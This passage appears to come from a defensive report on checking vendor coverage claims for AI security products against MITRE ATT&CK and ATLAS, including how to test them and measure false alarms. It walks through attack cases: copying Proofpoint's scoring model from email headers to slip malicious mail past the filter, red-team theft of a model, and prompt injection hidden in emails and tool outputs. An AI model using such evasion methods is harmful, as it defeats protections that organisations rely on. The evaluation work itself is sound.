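ATLAS also leaves room for choice in how attacks are classified. For example, copying a model through queries can count as either Exfiltration or AI Attack Staging. Equal or different ATLAS percentages therefore may not show whether two vendors detect the same attacks.

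#### How far the results apply

The study is strong evidence about labels, but it did not test whether the rules work. It covered rule-based endpoint products from 2022, so its percentages do not apply to current products or to AI defences. Its main finding should still apply to both, because the catalogues define a technique as a general method, which can produce many different events, and each rule is written to match only particular ones.

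MITRE staff largely agreed when the researchers showed them the results. MITRE already warns in its guidelines against treating the matrix as a bingo card to fill in, and against assuming that detecting one way of performing a technique is enough. One staff member thought that different labels might be useful. That is plausible for an analyst trying to understand an alert, since several descriptions may be true at once, but different labels don't help a buyer compare totals.

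Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that their customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The researchers found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising. Twelve of the advertisements cited results from the ATT&CK Evaluations, product tests sponsored by MITRE Engenuity, an organisation linked to MITRE. MITRE Engenuity's guidelines recommend looking at the details of each detection, but the advertisements reported headline figures such as coverage. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these tests to judge how the products perform, instead of relying on the labels vendors give their rules.

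Coverage percentages were still in use in 2026. SCYTHE's advice on version 19 of ATT&CK includes correcting board reports that quote them. Nuth (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK for Cloud*, calls it a warning sign if a security team answers a question about its coverage with "We're at 78%". Nuth works in marketing at the security company Tenable, so at least some vendors now see an advantage in criticising the percentage.

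### Scoring the response and its strength

A map that records only whether a technique is covered doesn't distinguish a precise rule from a noisy one. Nuth recommends scoring each detection as low, medium or high confidence instead. For AI defences, a useful score would also include the response to each detection.

Suppose a vendor claims to cover three kinds of attack. A scored map of its product might look like this:

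| Attack | Response | Strength | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Block | High | Stopped 95% of new jailbreaks in a test |
| Indirect prompt injection | Alert | Low | Caught 10% of attacks hidden in tool outputs |
| Copying a model through queries | Log | None | Stores every query, but no rule searches them |

By a yes-or-no count, the product covers all three attacks, but it reliably blocks only one and would raise an alert for about one in ten injections. A buyer worried mainly about injected instructions in email can see from this breakdown that the product is a poor choice, which a coverage figure of 100% would have hidden.

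The score depends on who assigns it and whether it applies to a whole technique or something narrower. Vendors assigned the risk scores in the endpoint study. Virkud and colleagues found that these scores varied widely between rules for the same technique, even within one product. A single score for a technique can therefore obscure the difference between a good rule for one form of the attack and a poor rule for another. Scores for sub-techniques, or for the particular attacks in a test, would be more informative.

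Turning the scores back into a percentage brings back some of the original problem. If high strength counts as 1, low strength as 0.25 and none as 0, the product in the table scores 42%. If low strength counts as 0.5, it scores 50%. Neither weight is obviously better, so the vendor could choose whichever gives the higher score.

### Whether to count attacks that the product cannot see

A vendor may want to leave out techniques that its product could never detect, arguing that a coverage percentage should measure the product's quality. For example, no prompt filter, however good, can detect an attacker renting a server. Including that technique in the total lowers every filter's score by the same proportion, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between filters.

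Keeping such techniques in the total may make products worse. A vendor that wants a higher percentage can write a vague rule for a technique it cannot detect reliably, and the rule will produce false alarms. Virkud and colleagues warn that covering every ATT&CK technique could mean sacrificing rule quality.

The argument for keeping these attacks in the count is that the buyer still faces them. A company that reads "100% of detectable techniques" may conclude that it needs no other protection, but the figure excludes attacks such as a poisoned model that someone else published. Nuth quotes a colleague at Tenable, Liat Hayun, who says that tools limited to runtime "miss most attack paths" because those paths start earlier. Tenable sells products for finding weaknesses before an attack, and Nuth's article gives no data for "most". Still, an attack that begins where the product cannot detect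 it can harm the buyer.

Excluding techniques also lets the vendor decide which ones count as undetectable, and vendors disagree. In the endpoint study, the three products together had rules for 4 of ATT&CK's 10 Reconnaissance techniques and 2 of its 7 Resource Development techniques, so at least one vendor evidently thought each of these six was worth trying to detect. But the rules were weak. Splunk lost its coverage of Reconnaissance when the researchers counted only high-risk rules, and Elastic lost its coverage of Resource Development when they removed just the low-risk ones.

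How much the exclusion matters depends on the figure. Expel could have left out its three uncovered tactics and advertised 13 out of 13, or 100%. Crone instead keeps them in and reports 13 out of 16. For the guardrails links, by contrast, leaving out the same three tactics changes the results only slightly:

| Unit | Full catalogue | Without the three tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
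| Techniques | 18 of 101 (18%) | 16 of 77 (21%) |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 23 of 178 (13%) | 20 of 122 (16%) |

Removing whole tactics excludes too much, because the target can observe some of their techniques. Removing only the ten techniques in those tactics that never reach the target, even in their most visible form, leaves 91 techniques. Guardrails have links to 17 of these, or 19%.

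A buyer has better reasons than a vendor to leave techniques out. A company that uses only a chatbot can ignore attacks that apply only to image classifiers. Nuth goes further and suggests starting from the three to five hacking groups or campaign types most relevant to the company's industry, which typically gives 40 to 80 ATT&CK techniques. This is sensible for ordinary intrusions, where MITRE has long records of what particular groups do. It is riskier for AI systems, because MITRE has so far recorded real attackers using fewer than half of the techniques in ATLAS, and the next attack may use one of the others.

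A coverage statement that lists every technique but separates those the defence cannot observe is fair to both vendor and buyer. For guardrails, it would list 17 techniques with a link, 74 without one, and 10 that only the attacker or a third party can observe. The vendor would not be held responsible for those ten, but the buyer would know to look for other protection against them, such as testing downloaded models before use.

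## How to check a coverage claim

A buyer can check much of a coverage claim on paper before testing the product. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the edition of the catalogue that the claim refers to.
2. Get the list of techniques behind the figure.
3. For each technique, write down where the attack step takes place, which data source would show it and how the product responds.
4. Remove the techniques for which the product has no data source.
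5. Test the rest with several procedures each.
6. Measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.
7. Repeat the checks after updates.

The first four steps require only documents, so a researcher can also apply them to any vendor that publishes its list. If a vendor won't share the list even with customers, nobody outside the company can check the figure, and buyers should disregard it.

### Fixing the edition

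MITRE labels each edition of ATLAS with a year and month (2026.07 for the July file) and gives every tactic and technique a creation date. ATT&CK has version numbers, which can change between main releases. For example, MITRE followed version 19 with 19.1 and, in August 2026, 19.2.

If a vendor doesn't name the edition, the total number of techniques may identify it. Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) describes an UltraViolet service that maps a customer's detections to both ATT&CK and ATLAS. The company reports that a trial found a way to raise coverage from 59 to 136 of 222 techniques. That total matches version 19 of ATT&CK, so the trial provides no evidence about the service's ATLAS map.

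The same check works for claims about gaps in the catalogue itself, and it exposes an error in a March 2026 draft note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. According to the note, ATLAS lacks Lateral Movement and Command and Control as tactics. The July 2026 data file lists both, with creation dates earlier than the note: 27 October 2025 for Lateral Movement and 11 April 2024 for Command and Control (MITRE, 2026).

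The note's counts of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques match those in MITRE's September 2025 edition. MITRE added Lateral Movement to the catalogue the following month, so this half of the claim was once true but had been out of date for about five months.

The note's mistake about Command and Control is different, because the note was wrong even by the September 2025 edition it used. That edition had 15 tactics. The current file has 16, numbered from 0 to 15 without a gap, and only Lateral Movement has a creation date after September 2025. The other 15, including Command and Control, must therefore be the ones in the September edition.

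The note has two smaller problems of the same kind. It proposes the identifier AML.T0093 for a new technique, but the July 2026 file already uses that identifier, in a case where someone used prompt injection to get into a mathematics application. The note's figures for version 16 of ATT&CK differ from the 203 techniques and 453 sub-techniques that MITRE counted in the Enterprise matrix in October 2024.

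A company that built its coverage map from this note would leave out two tactics, and it might commission its own definitions of attacks that MITRE had already described. Anyone can find the error in a few minutes by searching the data file for the tactics' names.

### From a percentage to a list

The list should have one row for each technique or sub-technique, with the place, the data source and the response beside it. The data source has to be specific. "AI telemetry" is too vague to check, whereas "the text of retrieved documents before it enters the prompt" tells the buyer what the product needs to read. Here is how four rows of an imaginary vendor's list might look:

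| Claimed technique | Place | Data source | Response | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Target | Text of retrieved documents | Block | Tests it |
| Train Proxy via Replication | Target, then attacker's machine | Query log with account names | Alert | Tests the querying only |
| Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Target | Outgoing mail log, not connected | None | Removes it until someone connects the log |
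| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Third party's site | None | None | Removes it |

The vendor would report four techniques, but only two are ready for testing. The buyer still needs protection against the other two, so it keeps them on its own list of risks.

Having a data source is only the minimum, since some sources are much better than others. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre at MITRE, ranks log sources by six measures. Three describe the source itself: fidelity (how rich and precise the data is), noise (how much data it generates) and timeliness (how soon after the activity the record arrives). Timeliness is especially important if a vendor claims to block attacks, because a log that arrives ten minutes late can only be used to raise an alert.

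A source can also be listed as available but contain nothing useful. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports on a study in which the security company Conifers examined 14,652 detections among its customers. In the average organisation, 47% needed attention, although a coverage dashboard would show all of them as deployed. Some relied on data that had stopped arriving or had changed format. Others searched the wrong table or had conditions that could never be true.

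Conifers' 47% includes duplicates and rules that raise too many false alarms, so it is not the share of detections that fail to fire. Conifers also sells a remedy for the problem, but the failures it describes are easy to check for. The buyer can ask to see one recent record from each data source in the buyer's own systems, and then ask which field in that record the detection reads.

### Tracing one attack through the list

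To check whether a defence could interrupt a whole attack, a buyer can take a case study from MITRE's ATLAS and ask who could have seen each step. A list of separate techniques doesn't show whether the defence could do this. In one suitable case, researchers got malicious emails past a filter made by the security company Proofpoint.

The filter used a model to score emails, and the researchers found that it left the scores in the headers, the technical lines sent with each message. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a copy of the model on them. They used the copy to learn what kinds of content scored well. The last column of the table is a judgement about which control could have helped.

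| Step | ATLAS tactic | Who could have seen it | Control that would have had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the scores in the headers | Discovery | Only the researchers; the filter saw an ordinary email | Removing the scores before delivery |
| Sending many emails to collect scores | AI Model Access | Whoever monitored the filter's traffic | A monitor that compares emails over time and across senders |
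| Training the copy | AI Attack Staging | Only the researchers | None at this point |
| Studying the copy | AI Attack Staging | Only the researchers | None at this point |
| Sending malicious emails that score well | Impact | Whoever monitored the filter's traffic, and the recipients | A second check that does not use the score, such as opening attachments on an isolated machine |

A runtime defence could have detected the preparation only while the researchers were sending emails to collect scores. Even then, those emails may not have stood out, because a mail filter receives newsletters and other bulk mail all day. By the time the malicious emails arrived, the researchers had already learned to fool the defence that checked them.

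The most useful control in the table is removing the scores from the email headers, which would make the copying harder but wouldn't detect anything. An attacker could perhaps still learn which emails arrived, but that is much less information than a score for each email.

The trace also shows why the buyer should ask which event triggers an alert. MITRE classifies the training in this case as Train Proxy via Replication and records sending the emails as a separate step under AI Model Access. The training happened offline, so a vendor that claims to detect Train Proxy via Replication would have had to detect the emails.

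The target may also be able to detect a step filed under Resource Development. In a case study of an attack on Kaspersky's malware detector, MITRE files one step under that category as the acquisition of a dataset, but according to its description, the researchers also scanned the files with Kaspersky's product to label them. That product sends features of each file to a model in the cloud, so Kaspersky could have recorded the scans. A buyer who relies on the category alone would mark this step as invisible to the target.

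The same method shows which kind of product a company is missing. In another case study, a red team (testers who act as attackers) logged in with a valid account, found the target model and its training data, and copied both. The team prepared the inputs for its attack offline, tested them on the live interface, and then used them. Login and file records could have revealed the theft of the model. A filter on the model's inputs could not have detected anything until the team began testing on the live interface, when it already had a complete copy of the model.

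### Choosing procedures to test

A product may detect one way of carrying out a technique and miss the others. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) proposes counting each behaviourally distinct way separately, and calls each one an implementation. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows with a command, with a script or by editing the registry directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, although an ordinary coverage map would show the technique as covered.

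Feffer also scores each detection on robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal, and precision is how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for a particular filename is precise but not robust, since the attacker can rename the file.

MITRE has built a calculator that reads detection rules in a common public format and calculates all three measures. It covers ATT&CK techniques and uses Windows event records, so a buyer of an AI defence has to list the implementations by hand. For indirect prompt injection, the list could include instructions in an email, a web page, a spreadsheet and a tool's output, some worded as commands and others as normal business text. The detectors described earlier performed very differently across such formats, so testing with emails alone would be a poor basis for buying one.

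Testers should first run each attack with the defence switched off. If the attack fails, perhaps because the model ignores the instruction, a later "block" doesn't show that the product works. With the defence on, they should record whether it blocked the action, raised an alert or only kept a log, and how long any alert took to reach a person. They should also have time to revise failed attempts, since a real attacker would revise them too.

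One test should not count for several entries on the coverage map. The security company NetSPI gives the example of a single Windows registry change that belongs to two techniques and three tactics. A vendor that detects this change could claim all five entries without testing any other way of achieving them.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a product blocks a share p of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks all n of them is pⁿ. The lowest rate that a perfect score supports at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

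p = 0.05^(1/n)

A product that blocks 86% of attempts would block 20 out of 20 by luck in about one test in 20. A perfect score in 20 attempts therefore supports a block rate above about 86%, but not the 95% or 99% that a vendor might advertise. The table gives the number of attempts needed to support higher rates.

| Claimed blocking rate | Attempts needed if the product blocks all | Attempts needed if it misses one |
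|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A single miss makes a large difference in a small test. If the product blocks 19 of 20 attempts, its measured block rate is 95%, but the test supports only a claim that the true rate is above about 78%.

These figures apply only to attempts like those in the test. A filter that recognises one wording of a hidden instruction will probably recognise most rewordings of it, so 20 rewordings are not 20 independent attempts. The test also gives no information about procedures the testers left out, however many attempts it includes. If all 59 attempts put the instruction in an email, a perfect score doesn't tell the buyer whether the defence would detect one in a spreadsheet.

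Spreading the attempts over more procedures leaves less evidence about each one. If a technique has eight procedures and the testers divide 59 attempts among them, each gets about seven. Blocking all seven supports only a block rate above 65% for that procedure. If all 59 attempts are blocked, the overall result still supports a rate above 95% against an attacker who chooses among the eight at random, but a real attacker who finds the weakest one will keep using it. Testing each of the eight to the 95% standard would take 472 attempts for this technique alone.

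Few buyers can test every technique thoroughly, so they need to choose. They could start with the techniques that many attacks depend on. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that MITRE identified such techniques for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team mapped incidents to ATLAS, drew the sequence of steps in each attack and deduced which "chokepoint" techniques attackers rely on. A company that runs similar agents could spend most of its test budget on those. For other techniques, a few attempts can at least reveal a detection that never works.

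### Measuring false alarms

A product that blocks everything would pass all these tests, so the buyer also needs to run it on ordinary traffic. The buyer's own traffic is best, because false alarm rates vary so much between kinds of text. The buyer can set the product to alert without blocking for a few weeks, then have someone review the alarms and decide which were real.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a product raises none on 300 independent harmless requests, the result supports a false positive rate below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a false alarm, and 0.05% takes about 6,000. A busy service needs rates this low, and a demonstration with a hundred harmless prompts is far too small to establish them.

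The period over which the buyer measures false alarms should include the company's unusual but legitimate work, such as the end of the financial year or a security team's own research. The buyer should use the same threshold for this measurement as for the attack tests. Otherwise a vendor could show a high detection rate at a sensitive setting and a low false alarm rate at a less sensitive one, although no customer could get both at once.

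### Tools for running the tests

MITRE has begun to build tests for ATLAS itself. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that MITRE's Secure AI project had produced guidance and playbooks for emulation, which tests defences by imitating attackers' known methods. The first scenarios involved prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and testers could swap in different models. MITRE planned to release the code publicly and use plugins to connect it to Caldera, its software for automating such exercises. These scenarios cover only a small part of ATLAS.

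Another starting point is ZIRAN, an open testing tool with a library of attacks on AI agents. Its *MITRE ATLAS Mapping* page explains how each attack relates to the catalogue. The page names the edition it uses, October 2025, which had 86 techniques (15 fewer than in July 2026). It also lists two tactics that the tool covers only partly, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Many vendors could improve their own coverage pages by naming the edition they use and the tactics they only partly cover.

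The mapping still needs careful reading. ZIRAN links its basic attempt to override a model's instructions to four entries: prompt injection, its direct form, jailbreaks and LLM Prompt Crafting. Sending the prompt tests whether a system resists direct injection. LLM Prompt Crafting describes an attacker writing the prompt, and sending it cannot test whether anyone would notice that earlier step. ZIRAN's reports list weaknesses in the AI system, so a buyer who wants to judge a separate defence should compare results with and without it.

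### Independent testing

The closest model in ordinary security software is the ATT&CK Evaluations, which MITRE has run since 2018. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, explains the method. MITRE picks a real group of attackers and repeats its documented behaviour with the same tools in the same order. For each small step, MITRE records whether a product reported it and how informative the report was.

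MITRE publishes these records without scores or rankings, so someone else, usually the vendor, calculated any percentage in an advertisement. Vendors can get a high figure by counting every kind of detection, although an analyst can learn what the attacker was doing and how only from the two highest grades. In 2021, one step could produce several detections, so a careless calculation could give more than 100%. MITRE has since changed its measures several times, and results from different years are not comparable.

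The tests are also easier than a real attack. MITRE names the group of attackers months in advance, and vendors can adjust their products before and during the test. MITRE does mark any detection that appeared only after a change. A marketing employee at the security company Exabeam calls the result "MITRE Mode", a configuration nobody would use in practice. IT-Administrator adds that one can learn little from high detection figures about false alarms or the work of running the product.

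Independent tests of AI runtime defences in 2026 include two comparisons of injection detectors. Liu tested fifteen on the outputs of agents' tools, and Shire and Kim tested seven on users' prompts, though they had trained some of the seven themselves. Both studies measured false alarms as well as attacks caught, which makes them more useful to a buyer than a detection rate alone. But they only tested how well a detector classifies text, so they don't cover permission checks, query limits, logging or whether anybody responds to an alert. Their attacks also did not adapt to each detector.

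A better test for AI defences would use a step-by-step attack, as the ATT&CK Evaluations do, but keep some procedures secret until the day of the test. It would fix each product's settings in advance and mix the attack with ordinary traffic. It should also include at least one attack with offline steps, like the one on Proofpoint, and report those steps as ones the products could not observe.

### Repeating the checks

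The results are out of date once the catalogue, the product or the buyer's own system changes. After a new edition of ATLAS, the buyer has to review the list again but may not need new tests, since MITRE may only have renamed or moved a technique. After an update to a detector or the model behind it, the buyer has to repeat the attack tests and the false alarm measurement, because either result may change. If the buyer gives its agent a new tool, it has to check the data sources again, because the product may not read that tool's outputs.

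Between these larger reviews, the company can send a harmless test message through each channel every day and check that the expected alert arrives. For example, an email with an instruction to look up a made-up document would show whether the defence still reads incoming mail. One message a day is too few to measure a detection rate, but it would soon show if a log has stopped arriving. The company should also keep the original attack tests and run them unchanged after each update, adding new ones as needed. If it replaced the tests each time, it could not tell whether a lower score came from a worse product or from harder attacks.
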